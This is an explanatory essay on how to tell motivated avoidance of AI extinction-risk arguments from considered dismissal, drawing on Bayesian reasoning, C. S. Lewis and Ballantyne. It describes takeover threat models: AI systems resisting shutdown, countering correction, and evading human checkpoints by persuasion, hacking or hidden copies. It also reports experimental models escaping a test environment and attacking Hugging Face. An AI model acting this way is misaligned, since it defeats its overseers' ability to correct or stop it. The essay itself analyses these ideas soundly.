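# How to tell motivated avoidance of AI risk arguments from reasoned dismissal

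## Considered dismissal, defensive avoidance and the arguments at issue

Some AI researchers, philosophers and heads of AI companies think that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. Many other people reject the arguments for this view (AI risk arguments) or give them little weight. Some have weighed the arguments and found them weak, while others may be avoiding an unwelcome conclusion. The difference is hard to see from outside, because a programmer who has found a flaw in the argument and one who can't bear to think about it may both shrug and change the subject.

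People on every side claim they can tell avoidance from reasoned dismissal, and several such claims appeared in September 2026. Over the summer, the AI company OpenAI had reported that experimental models broke out of their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where programmers store code. Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, then resigned from OpenAI's rival Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. President Trump responded on Monday 14 September with six social media posts. According to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and grouped the fear of AI with the Russia investigation and global warming. On the same day, in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in The Nation magazine, Futrelle (2026) accused a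 large group of progressive critics of "reflexively dismissing" the summer's reports as marketing. Those critics had little in common with Trump except that they also dismissed the concerns.

In much of the quarrel, each side explained the other's belief by what the other stood to gain. In a post that appears in Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*, Trump wrote that the people who warn about AI would turn out to be working for someone hostile to American interests. His adviser David Sacks speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the uproar was a coordinated "psyop" tied to election season and to competition from open-source AI. According to The Free Press Journal, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, blamed effective altruism, a philanthropic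 movement, and its supposed wish to take AI out of the hands of ordinary Americans. The concerned (people who give AI catastrophe a substantial probability) did the same to the skeptical (people who give it a very low one, or reject the question). The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* sets Trump's dismissal beside his $500 billion Stargate venture and his purchases of shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies with AI projects. Noah Smith wrote on his blog Noahpinion that progressives had spent years telling themselves that AI doesn't really work.

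Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and he took the oddity as evidence of a hoax, while Smith took it as a clear sign that the leaders' worry is sincere. Neither inference helps much in judging whether the machines are dangerous, which requires looking at the argument itself.

### The argument in four steps

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe two routes by which AI might end humanity. People might do it, by accident or out of malice, for instance with a pathogen that an AI system helped them design. Or AI systems might pursue goals of their own that conflict with human survival. Most of the dispute concerns systems with goals of their own, and the case for worrying about them goes roughly like this:

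1. AI systems come to surpass people at nearly all mental work, perhaps quickly. Irving John Good described one way in 1965: a system that can improve its own intelligence thereby gets better at improving it, and the process feeds itself.
2. The aims of such a system may differ from what its makers wanted, because nobody knows how to specify exactly what people want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then he tried to eat.
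3. Almost any final aim gives a system reasons to stay in operation, gain resources, increase its abilities and protect its aim from alteration. The name for this is instrumental convergence: very different final goals lead to the same intermediate goals, which have no value in themselves and serve only as means.
4. A system that out-plans people would foresee their attempts to correct it and would counter them. Humanity might get only one chance, and the loss could be irreversible.

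According to the third step, a system with any task, even a harmless one, has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it could not then finish the task. Newcomers often misread this as a prediction that machines will turn malicious or power-hungry. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, objects that evolution gave people their drive to control resources and that engineers have no reason to build such a drive into a machine. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes him and replies that such drives appear for economic and game-theoretic reasons without anyone installing them. Whether they do is a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main dispute.

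Another crux concerns the first step. The psychologist Steven Pinker holds that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity or machines to become all-knowing. It requires that each generation of models be better than the last, as has happened so far, and that there be no particular reason for the improvement to stop just short of human level.

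Because the steps form a chain, people who differ modestly on each one can end up far apart. If someone gives each of the four steps a probability of 80 percent, granted the steps before it, the conclusion has a probability of about 41 percent. At 50 percent a step it falls to about 6 percent, and at 20 percent a step to 0.16 percent. These figures only illustrate the structure, and the multiplication understates the danger if several chains lead to the same end. So a tiny probability can result from ordinary doubts about each step. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces a passage from that year in which Pinker objects to chains of abstract reasoning that pile one dubious assumption on another.

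### What considered dismissal looks like

Considered dismissal means rejecting AI risk arguments, or giving them little weight, for reasons that the person has weighed and would give up, along with the dismissal, if they failed. The last condition is the demanding one, because anyone can recite a reason that their dismissal doesn't depend on.

There are certainly reasons to be had. Swoboda and colleagues collected three popular arguments from interviews, blogs and opinion pages and rewrote each as premises and a conclusion. (They were reconstructing a line of thought, and they do not claim that any named critic accepts every premise.)

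According to their Distraction Argument, talk about extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is doing now. Such talk supposedly brings hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies keep public discussion on the future, and leads politicians to legislate for machines that do not exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues find the evidence thin. The success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry more simply, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while he vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. Political scientists at the University of Zurich tested part of the claim in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. As SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) reports, headlines about catastrophe made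 readers more afraid of catastrophe, but the readers still worried more about present problems such as bias and job losses. The experiments didn't test how legislators spend their time, so they don't rule out a narrower version of the argument. But no version requires rejecting any of the four steps in the argument for extinction risk, so someone could accept the Distraction Argument and still think extinction quite likely.

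The Argument from Human Frailty holds that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings, such as designers who lack foresight, users who believe the hype and regulators who serve themselves. It concludes that working on these failings, which is worth doing anyway, will handle the threat, so few resources need to go to scenarios of machine takeover. Swoboda and colleagues question whether such failings are the only source of danger. Several research groups might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous between them. A defender can call that a failing too (a failure to coordinate, say), but if every technological disaster counts as human frailty by definition, the premise no longer helps anyone decide what to do. Finding out which failings matter most may also require studying the takeover scenarios.

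Some people think humanity would stop in time. Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was not to build one. Others argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips until someone had automated the whole economy, or that people would notice the trouble and switch it off. In the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, each of these is a moment when humans can step in. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could get around any checkpoint that comes after its creation, by persuasion, hacking or hidden copies of itself. This is their weakest reply, because it assumes that a superintelligence has nearly unlimited abilities by definition, which is part of what the skeptic doubts. Their reply is stronger for the checkpoint before anyone builds such a system, when people would have to recognize the danger and then agree to stop. No leading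 company joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023. The autumn of 2026 gives some support to both sides, since several company heads recognized a danger and asked for a slower pace, while the president of the United States called the danger a hoax.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that none of the three arguments justifies setting the risk aside. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that the people who use these arguments are avoiding anything, since people often weigh bad arguments sincerely.

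The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI rest on no special knowledge. An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires, and an astronomer can estimate that of an asteroid strike from a theory of orbits. Nobody has past extinctions from AI to count or a tested theory that yields a figure, so on this argument an expert's "10 percent" expresses a hunch. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* similarly complains that the percentages AI company employees gave in September 2026 make guesswork look like mathematics. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes the assumption that the people who make a technology must know best what it will do to the world.

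On this view, surveys don't help much, because the average of thousands of hunches is still a hunch. Smith cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 percent, depending on the wording. But if nothing supports 10 percent, nothing supports a hundredth of a percent either. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust the figures, but a poor reason to feel confident that nothing will happen. Big Technology seems to accept this, since the same article calls it unwise to discount the fears completely.

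### Motivated reasoning and defensive avoidance

Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by a person's wishes, such as for comfort, belonging, income or meaning. The standard reference is a 1990 paper by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. It differs from lying because the person believes the conclusion. They still need reasons and usually find some, but the wish affects which reasons they look for and when they stop looking. Yampolskiy suggests several wishes that could bias people against AI risk arguments. Researchers and executives have careers, funding and stock options that depend on unobstructed development. He also quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum, who thinks that a machine able to outperform people could threaten their sense of self-worth, and that some would therefore reject even true information about it.

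Defensive avoidance is a narrower idea. It means avoiding or discounting an argument *because its conclusion is unwelcome*. Someone might leave the article unread, or read it and seize on the first objection that lets them set it aside.

Alan Turing described a bare form of this avoidance in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. One of the objections he considered, "heads in the sand", holds that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, and continues: "Let us hope and believe that they cannot do so." Turing thought this too insubstantial to need refuting, as Yampolskiy recounts. He was discussing whether machines could think, not whether they might kill anyone, but the same pattern applies to AI risk. The objection fails as an argument, because how dreadful an outcome would be has no bearing on whether it is possible, but it is still useful as a description of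 what might be going on in someone's head. Few people would put it so baldly, though. Someone who is moved by dread will probably offer a more respectable objection, and may well believe it.

The term "AI risk denier" turns this suspicion into a label. Yampolskiy dates his own first use of it to 2015. In his 2021 survey, he borrowed from the language of climate change denial and defined AI risk denial as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. He counted rejecting the risks of existing systems as denial, but he called doubt about future superintelligent systems skepticism, a milder term, because the evidence was weaker and nobody could test machines that did not exist. But the consensus he meant was that of the AI safety community, which people tend to join because they are already worried. He also wrote that a sharp mind would find it difficult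 to study the best literature and remain unconvinced. That is a lot to assume at the outset, because it would mean that considered dismissal hardly exists and that any remaining disagreement needs some other explanation.

*AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey of the same name by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), is inconsistent on this point. In the introduction, they promise to implicitly reveal the critics' motivations, but they later write that they cannot in good faith comment on whether any skeptic's argument has an ulterior motive.

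### Explanations that are neither

Plenty of dismissal is neither considered nor defensive, because the person may never have met the argument or may have met only a weak version of it. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, an online discussion among AI safety researchers, one commenter guessed that Pinker, who had mocked the idea of a tool developing an "alpha-male lust for domination", might never have read about instrumental convergence. Such a guess can go out of date. By September 2026 Pinker had at least met the standard example, the paperclip maximizer, a machine that sacrifices humanity to a trivial goal. He discussed it in an open letter published that month and argued that such scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, though a critic can still reply that instrumental convergence requires no such desire. A Chinese-language summary of the letter,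 IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, adds that he admitted underestimating how capable language models would become, and that he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously.

A person may also judge that the argument isn't worth the time. When someone asked the computer scientist Timnit Gebru to debunk an account of the Hugging Face attack, she answered that she had not spent decades on research to waste her time explaining that the Cookie Monster isn't real, according to The Nation. She has said that talk of existential threat is a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI. Nobody can read everything, so everyone has to make judgments like this about what an argument is likely to be worth. Such a judgment may be mistaken, but it can come from someone who isn't at all frightened by the conclusion.

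Finally, people say things in public that they don't believe, or believe only in a weaker form. Yampolskiy records the advice to keep quiet about AI risk in case talking about it loses the field funding or brings regulation. A researcher who follows that advice may be quite worried in private, and the advice has distorted only what they say, not their reasoning. The word "hoax" can also misrepresent what a speaker believes. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told journalists that the president meant only that people are not all going to be dead in ten years. If Johnson is right, the president was making a much weaker claim than the word suggests, and many people who are concerned about AI risk would accept it.

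### Mixed cases, and the five signs

Motives and reasons can also both be at work in one person. Imagine an engineer with stock options in an AI company who holds that nobody gets a self-preserving machine without programming self-preservation in. She has money riding on that belief, and she has a technical argument for it. Maybe the argument would have convinced her if she had owned no stock. Maybe the stock made her stop reading once she had found the argument. The definition of considered dismissal suggests what to ask: if someone showed her a system that resisted shutdown although nobody had programmed it to, would she change her mind? She may not know. The honest answer may be that she would change it somewhat, and more slowly than a colleague without the stock, in which case "considered" and "defensive" describe the two ends of a scale and she sits somewhere along it. (Whether she is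 *right* is a separate matter, even if the money turns out to have moved her.)

Nobody can observe a motive directly, so people infer motives from conduct. A sign is observable conduct that someone offers as evidence that a belief is motivated. Careful reasoners sometimes show each of the five signs below, so a single sign is weak evidence without more information about the case.

- Refusal to engage: the person will not read, hear or discuss the arguments.
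- Uneven scrutiny: the person demands much more of evidence that AI is dangerous than of evidence that it is safe.
- Changing objections: when one objection fails the person moves to another, and the conclusion stays where it was.
- Emotional reactions: the person meets the argument with ridicule, anger, fear or a conspicuous calm.
- Failure to update: events that ought to change the person's degree of belief leave it untouched.

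## What a sign can show about a motive, and a motive about a belief

Someone who says that a skeptic is "in denial" about AI usually makes two inferences, first from conduct to motive (he changed the subject, so he can't face it) and then from motive to belief (he can't face it, so he is wrong, or at least has no good reason for what he says). Either inference can fail without the other. He may have changed the subject because he had to leave, or he may be unable to face it and still be right that AI is harmless.

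### From conduct to motive

A sign is evidence of avoidance only if avoiders show it more often than considered dismissers do. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often. If 60 percent of avoiders change the subject when AI risk comes up, and 40 percent of considered dismissers do too, the ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating (changing one's degree of belief in response to evidence), combines this ratio with the base rate, which is the share of dismissals that are defensive before anyone looks at a sign. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

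$$\frac{P(\text{defensive}\mid\text{sign})}{P(\text{considered}\mid\text{sign})}=\frac{P(\text{defensive})}{P(\text{considered})}\times\frac{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{defensive})}{P(\text{sign}\mid\text{considered})}$$

In words, the odds after seeing the sign equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 people who dismiss AI risk arguments are avoiders and 700 are considered dismissers. When AI risk comes up, 180 of the avoiders and 280 of the considered dismissers change the subject. Of the 460 people who change the subject, then, 39 percent are avoiders. The formula gives the same result, since multiplying odds of 3 to 7 by 1.5 gives 9 to 14. Changing the subject is therefore some evidence of avoidance, but an observer who concluded "denial" every time it happened would be wrong about three times in five.

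Suppose a second sign separates the groups better, with 40 percent of avoiders but only 10 percent of considered dismissers admitting that their main objection has failed and staying exactly as confident as before. The ratio is 4. Of the people who changed the subject, 72 of the 180 avoiders and 28 of the 280 considered dismissers also show this second sign, so 72 of the 100 people who show both signs are avoiders. Together, the two signs raise the probability of avoidance from 30 percent to 72 percent, and most of the increase comes from the second, which considered dismissers seldom show.

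Anyone who treats changing the subject as evidence of avoidance should also treat staying to talk as evidence against it. In the example, 120 avoiders and 420 considered dismissers stay and talk, so the probability that a person who stays is an avoider is 22 percent, down from 30 percent before the conversation.

### What breaks the sum

Multiplying the two ratios was valid only because the example treated the signs as independent within each group. Among avoiders, people who change the subject were assumed to be no more likely than the rest to stay confident after losing an objection, and the same was assumed among considered dismissers. Real signs often share a cause. A short-tempered man may refuse to read an article, mock the person who sent it and dismiss the next piece of news, all because of his temper. If someone shows all five of the signs that observers usually cite, each with a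 ratio of 1.5, multiplying the ratios raises the probability from 30 percent to 76 percent. But if the five always appear together because one trait produces them all, they count as a single sign, and the probability rises only to 39 percent.

Then there is the base rate, which nobody knows. The table shows what the same two signs would imply for different starting points.

| Base rate of avoidance | After the sign with ratio 1.5 | After both signs |
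|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 24% |
| 10% | 14% | 40% |
| 30% | 39% | 72% |
| 60% | 69% | 90% |
| 95% | 97% | 99% |

An observer's guess at the base rate probably depends on what the observer thinks of the arguments. Someone who shares Yampolskiy's view that few smart people remain unconvinced after reading the best literature might begin near the bottom row. At 95 percent, the signs have almost no effect, since seeing a skeptic stay and talk lowers the estimate only to 93 percent. An observer who starts there has therefore reached the diagnosis before looking at anyone's conduct. Ballantyne's *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015) cites experiments in which people expected others to be more biased than they turned out to be, which gives some reason to suspect that people guess too high.

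The likelihood ratio is easy to get wrong because it needs two percentages and people tend to collect only one. A worried blogger might keep a file on fifty people he considers to be in denial, and find that thirty of them changed the subject when he raised AI risk. That gives him an estimate of 60 percent for people in denial, but he has no estimate for people who weighed the arguments and rejected them, because he keeps no file on them. If 60 percent of those people also change the subject, the sign doesn't help him tell the two groups apart, and if 70 percent do, it counts slightly *against* avoidance. Worse, if he added people to his file because they changed the subject, he'll find the sign in nearly all of them, whatever their motives.

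Guessing a person's motive is also unreliable. Ballantyne notes that observers often explain what people do by their character and overlook their situation. When a cyclist crashes, onlookers may think he is reckless, when he rides well but took a corner too fast because he was late. Similarly, observers probably underestimate how often deadlines, boredom or a bad previous conversation about AI would make a careful person change the subject.

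The two groups in the example also leave out people who barely know the argument, who may shrug too. To use the ratio on real people, an observer has to compare avoiders with everyone who isn't avoiding the argument, including those who barely know it.

### From motive to belief

Even if the signs proved that a man dismisses AI risk because he dreads it, that would settle nothing about AI. C. S. Lewis makes a similar point in *God in the Dock* using a bank balance. Lewis does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance. Someone who wonders whether this is wishful thinking can't find out by studying his psychology and has to do the sum. His wishes matter only if the arithmetic is wrong, in which case they may help explain the mistake.

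In an essay from the 1940s, C. S. Lewis gave the name Bulverism to the common habit of assuming that someone is wrong, without checking, and then explaining how he came to be so silly. He named it after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that her husband only says so because he is a man, and the boy concludes that "refutation is no necessary part of argument".

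Lewis aimed the essay at Freudians and Marxists, who traced other people's opinions to their complexes or their economic class. He asked them whether all thoughts are tainted in this way, or only some. If all of them are, then so are Freudianism and Marxism. If a tainted thought can still be true, then so can their opponents' thoughts. The sensible answer is that only some thoughts are tainted, but then somebody has to find out which. Lewis thinks that looking for the thinker's secret wishes is a hopeless way to do it, because no universe could be contrary to everyone's wishes all the time, so some of the things people would like to believe must be true. Plenty of people would like to believe that AI won't kill them, but that wish doesn't show that the belief is false.

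A related, older name is the genetic fallacy, which means concluding that a belief is false (or true) from how someone came to hold it. The engineer with stock options argued that machines protect themselves only if someone programs them to. Her argument would be equally good if it came from someone with no financial stake, and people have to examine machines to find out whether it holds.

Lewis also saw that both sides can attribute each other's views to self-interest indefinitely, as Trump's allies and critics do over AI. Even if each side were entirely right about the other's interests, that would not settle the question.

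### When the origin of a belief does matter

People often check where beliefs come from, and they should, because the cause of a belief is sometimes also a reason for it. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives an example. Roger White believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. This explains how he came to the belief and also gives his grounds for it, since Owen is usually a boy's name. If he had believed it only because he was hoping for a boy, the explanation would have contained no grounds.

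A woman looks at her wall clock and concludes that it is ten past four, then learns that the clock stopped last week. She no longer has any reason to believe it is ten past four, though it still might be. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a "debunking argument", because it uses an explanation of why someone holds a belief to show that the belief has less support than it seemed to. Someone who reasons this way commits the genetic fallacy only if they also conclude that the belief is false.

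Ballantyne studies the case where one person disagrees with another, judges the other to be biased, and therefore gives less weight to what they say. Everyone needs to do this sometimes, because nobody can check every statement they hear. He asks what justifies the judgment that the other person is biased, and examines four ways of reaching it.

One way to conclude that an opponent is biased is to start from trust in one's own opinion: I'm right, so he is mistaken, and since he is informed and intelligent and this was no mere slip, he must be biased. Ballantyne rejects this reasoning because it would let anyone dismiss any opponent, even one who plainly knows more. It resembles the thought that the case for AI risk is so clear that an intelligent critic must be in denial, or the opposite thought that the case is so silly that an intelligent believer must have an ulterior motive.

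But when the evidence compels an answer, something other than the evidence must explain why some people reject it. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who observes that some members of the Flat Earth Society are clever, know about the photographs from space and seem to be sincere. Few disputes have evidence that strong. In the case of AI risk, the relevant machines don't exist yet, and even people who take the danger seriously disagree widely about how likely it is.

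A more useful method is to identify something that is known to distort judgment. Suppose you attend a contest for high-school musicians and think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the reverse, and then you find out that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion, and you don't need to rely on your own opinion of the playing to do it, because parents are poor judges of their children's music whoever played better. (The example comes from another philosopher, David Christensen, who insists on exactly this kind of independent reason.)

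Ballantyne adds that if Aksel's father is a professional judge on the contest circuit, with special training in avoiding favoritism toward his own students, being a father may not distort his judgment much, and you'd be wrong to discount him as an ordinary parent. Ballantyne calls such things enlightening factors and points out that people rarely look for them in someone they disagree with. They look for an engineer's stock options but don't ask whether she has twice reported faults that delayed her own company's products, which would be some evidence that money doesn't easily sway her.

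The last method is to reason that one of us must be biased, and since I'm not, you must be. Ballantyne finds this reasoning in the work of the philosopher Richard Fumerton. But people generally see bias more readily in others than in themselves, so feeling unbiased is poor evidence of being unbiased.

Ballantyne concludes that people are entitled to debunk their opponents less often than they'd like, and that they should therefore hold many of their controversial opinions with less confidence. He makes an exception for easy cases, such as Aksel's father and scientists who are paid by an oil company and deny human-caused climate change.

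### Discounting a person's word

So a motive can affect how far to trust someone's judgment, and how much that matters depends on what the person has offered. Suppose the engineer tells a friend that she has looked into the extinction arguments and there is nothing in them. The friend hasn't read them and takes her word for it. This is testimony, so its value as evidence depends entirely on how reliable she is. If he later learns that she would have said the same thing whatever she had read, her statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning he was equally likely to hear it whether or not the danger is real. He should then go back to what he believed before she told him.

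He should *not* become more worried than he was before she spoke. People often seem to make this mistake when they treat the discovery of a motive as evidence for the other side. It is easy to make, because returning to an earlier level of worry can feel like being given a new reason to worry. If a hundred skeptics had reassured him, and he found out that most of them would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, he would be right to be more worried than he was the day before, because he had lost a reassurance, but he would have learned nothing new about AI.

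Now suppose that at dinner she says instead that no machine resists being switched off unless someone has programmed it to. He can test this claim, or ask someone who can, without knowing anything about her finances. Her motive still matters a little, because someone who wants a conclusion may leave out the evidence against it, and the friend can't check what he hasn't heard about. Ballantyne mentions a juror who knows that a lawyer will find experts for her own side, and who may discount them for that reason even if each one is honest. In the same way, evidence that the engineer is avoiding something gives her friend a reason to find out what the other side would say, but not a reason to reject what she said.

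Certainty about motives is rare, too, and the friend will usually be somewhere in the middle of the table above. Even at 72 percent, there is more than a one-in-four chance that the engineer has weighed the arguments and that her verdict means something, so the friend has reason to give it less weight but not to ignore it. A biased person's opinion can even count for more when it goes against the bias. If Aksel's father says that Kirsten played better, his opinion deserves extra attention because he would be very unlikely to say so unless it was true.

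### Diagnosing invented skeptics

People who worry about AI have written their own catalogs of motives for dismissing the risk. One, posted on an online AI safety forum, consists of stories about imaginary people around a tech conference. An executive is counting on AI for his career, a bigger house and his daughter's university fees, so he avoids the thought that it might be dangerous. A respected scientist learned in childhood to cope with a cold mother by telling himself that everything was fine, and he does the same with AI. A young researcher loses her nerve after hearing these two confident men and skips her slides about extinction. A podcast host can't picture how the catastrophe would happen. A software developer finds the people who warn about it so overwrought that he lumps them in with other activists. The author acknowledges that there are also rational arguments against the risk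 but doesn't discuss them.

In a story, the author can state the executive's motive as fact, but at a real conference observers see only conduct. The executive tells a journalist that his company has excellent security and tests its models thoroughly, which someone who had weighed the risk arguments and rejected them would also say. The scientist gets annoyed, says that only fear-mongering Luddites believe in such risks, and mentions months of testing, human supervision of critical systems and a prominent pessimist's failed prediction. His annoyance is weak evidence of motivated avoidance at best, since anyone who has answered the same question a hundred times may get annoyed. The journalist can check the points he makes, and would learn more from that than from asking about his motives.

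Not all the characters look defensive. The podcast host wants a concrete account of how an AI system could take over, and gets only general principles. A careful listener would ask for specifics too. His request would start to look like avoidance if someone gave him a detailed scenario and he found a new reason not to consider it. The young researcher hides her opinion for fear of looking foolish, then begins to doubt it because more experienced people disagree with her. Deferring to experts isn't irrational in itself, though the men she defers to would be poor choices if the stories about them were true.

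The list also has the same fault as the blogger's file. It contains only people whom the author portrays as defensive, or at least unreasonable, and nobody at the conference has read the arguments and dismissed them after finding a gap. The list is still useful as a set of hypotheses about what might be going on, and it might help readers notice something in themselves. One reader of the list recalled that he used to have no coherent reply to the arguments and found them fairly convincing, but thought the conclusion sounded silly. His recollection is better evidence than an outsider's diagnosis, although memory can also make a motive seem neater than it was.

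### The "AI denialism" exchange

In late 2025, Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs the company Unanimous AI, published an essay in Big Think diagnosing people who consider AI overrated. In an excerpt posted to a discussion forum as *The rise of AI denialism* (C C, 2025), Rosenberg states that AI keeps improving at a stunning pace by any objective measure. He then asks why the public believes that it is stalling, that its output is slop and that the boom is a bubble. He answers that society is entering denial, the first stage of grief, because humans may soon lose their intellectual supremacy to machines. Someone on the forum replied by quoting a description of Rosenberg's job.

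Lewis would have recognized the reply, but Rosenberg's essay is a less clear case. Rosenberg does assert that his opponents are wrong before he explains why they hold their view, which is the order Lewis asked for. But his claim that they are grieving is pure conjecture. People might call AI output slop because they are grieving or because they have seen a lot of bad AI output, and the essay's evidence fits both equally well. In a parallel article, *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*, Rosenberg calls it wishful thinking to regard AI as just another tech cycle, and says that the enormous investment comes from an expectation that AI will enter every part of daily life. No doubt it does, but that only tells us what investors expect, and their expectations may be shaped by their own wishes.

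The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, objected that the label "denialist" makes critics out to be frightened, ill-informed or wishful, when they actually reject the premises of the people selling AI. She also complained that Rosenberg argued with unnamed "pundits" and "influencers". Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) objected that a person who calls someone a denialist no longer has to deal with what they think. Bender's assurance that her side isn't afraid doesn't settle whether it is, because people who were afraid might say the same. But her conduct can be checked, and she has co-written a book of criticism, which is hard to describe as avoiding the subject.

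In her essay, Bender also turns down an invitation from Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, who had asked critics to push AI systems as hard as they could and see what the systems can do. She says it isn't her job to test products for tech companies. Her refusal to engage is very weak evidence of motivated avoidance, because someone who had thought hard about the industry and concluded that it does harm might well decline for the same reason.

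The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, uses the same label with more support. He applies it to, among other things, press coverage that portrays chatbots as unable to do basic tasks and forever prone to inventing facts, and he argues that these claims are false. The label adds nothing to that argument. Readers can test it by giving a chatbot some basic tasks, without knowing anything about journalists' feelings.

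Rosenberg and Bender are mainly concerned with problems other than extinction. Rosenberg wants people to prepare for AI agents that have made-to-order faces and influence whoever they talk to. Bender rejects the framing of both AI's promoters and the people who predict doom, and wants attention on the harms the industry causes now. If Rosenberg were right about everything, that would support only part of the first of the four steps in the argument for extinction risk (that AI will become very capable). A person could accept his whole essay and still have excellent reasons to think that AI won't kill anyone, so evidence of "AI denialism" in his sense isn't evidence of avoiding the extinction arguments.

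### Motive stories that fit anything

Some participants in these debates distrust all explanations based on motive because they are so easy to vary. One such explanation is that AI companies exaggerate the danger because it makes their products sound powerful. It works just as well to say that they play down the danger because doing so protects their profits and lets them think of themselves as builders of something wonderful. The same account can also explain why people dismiss the risk of nuclear war or climate change.

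The complaint about changing the subject seems to me the weaker of the two, if only because a general explanation can be true. People may put off thinking about dreadful things in general, whether nuclear war or AI. But dread alone can't explain why one person worries about climate change and dismisses the risk from AI while a neighbor does the reverse. Something else must differ between them, possibly just what they have read.

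If self-interest would be as likely to lead a company chief to warn about AI as to reassure everyone, then neither a warning nor a reassurance is evidence of self-interest, because the likelihood ratio is 1 in both cases. Both motives may exist and pull him in opposite directions. To learn which is stronger, someone has to say in advance what the proposed explanation rules out. For example, if stock options keep an engineer from worrying, she should worry more after she sells them, and colleagues who hold less stock should already worry more than she does on the same evidence. If neither happens, the explanation is doubtful. Even if both happen, she may have sold the stock because she had begun to worry, so experiments that assign the motive at random are helpful.

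## Refusing to engage with the arguments

A person has to know a little about an argument already to avoid it because it will upset them, and a headline is often enough. Suppose a father of two gets an article from a colleague on how AI could kill everyone. He expects that reading it will frighten him, so he closes the tab. He feels better at once, which probably makes him more likely to do the same next time. His opinion of AI doesn't change. If someone asks him a year later, he may say sincerely that he has never seen a good argument that AI is dangerous.

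He could also avoid the argument while appearing to engage with it. He might read only until he finds a sentence he can fault. Or he might address only the weakest version, such as the film plot in which robots come to hate people, and feel that he has dealt with the subject. This is hard to detect, even for him, because he really has done some thinking.

Avoiding an argument can be reasonable. A philosophy paper, *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016), describes a man, Charles, who tries for his own peace of mind not to think about whether his wife is faithful. If he can't help thinking about it, he tries to believe that she is and ignores any evidence that she isn't. According to the paper, Charles need not be irrational, because people have aims besides accurate beliefs. Someone who can do nothing about AI may likewise be happier not reading about it. But their lack of worry then gives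 other people no evidence that AI is safe.

### Giving up money to avoid an argument

Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017), in *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure*, measured how many people would give up a chance at extra money to avoid opposing views. They asked 202 Americans whether same-sex marriage should be legal throughout the United States, and 148 said yes. By default, participants would then read eight statements against their opinion, answer a question about each, and enter a draw for $10. They could choose to read eight statements supporting their opinion instead, but the prize would then be $7.

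Sixty-three percent of participants chose the smaller prize. Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage refused to read the other side at similar rates, 64 and 61 percent. In a repeat of the experiment with 245 other people, 62 percent refused. People with more extreme political views were no more likely to refuse than moderates.

The sacrifice was smaller than it sounds. Frimer and colleagues didn't tell participants the odds of winning, and if there was one prize for 202 people, the extra $3 was worth about a cent and a half to each of them. The researchers also acknowledge that they had no comparison group choosing between texts that neither supported nor opposed the participants' opinions. Some participants may have expected to read familiar statements faster. So the experiment doesn't show that 63 percent of people dread opposing arguments.

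Other surveys by the same researchers help explain why people refused. People knew less about their opponents' reasons than about their allies', so familiarity with the opposing arguments doesn't explain the refusals. In one survey of 236 Americans, people who imagined listening to an opponent of their view on same-sex marriage expected more anger, more effort and more damage to the relationship than those who imagined listening to an ally. These expectations accounted statistically for part of their lower interest in listening. That fits the story of the father and the article. However, participants rated their interest first and explained it afterwards, so some may have supplied a reason for a preference they already had.

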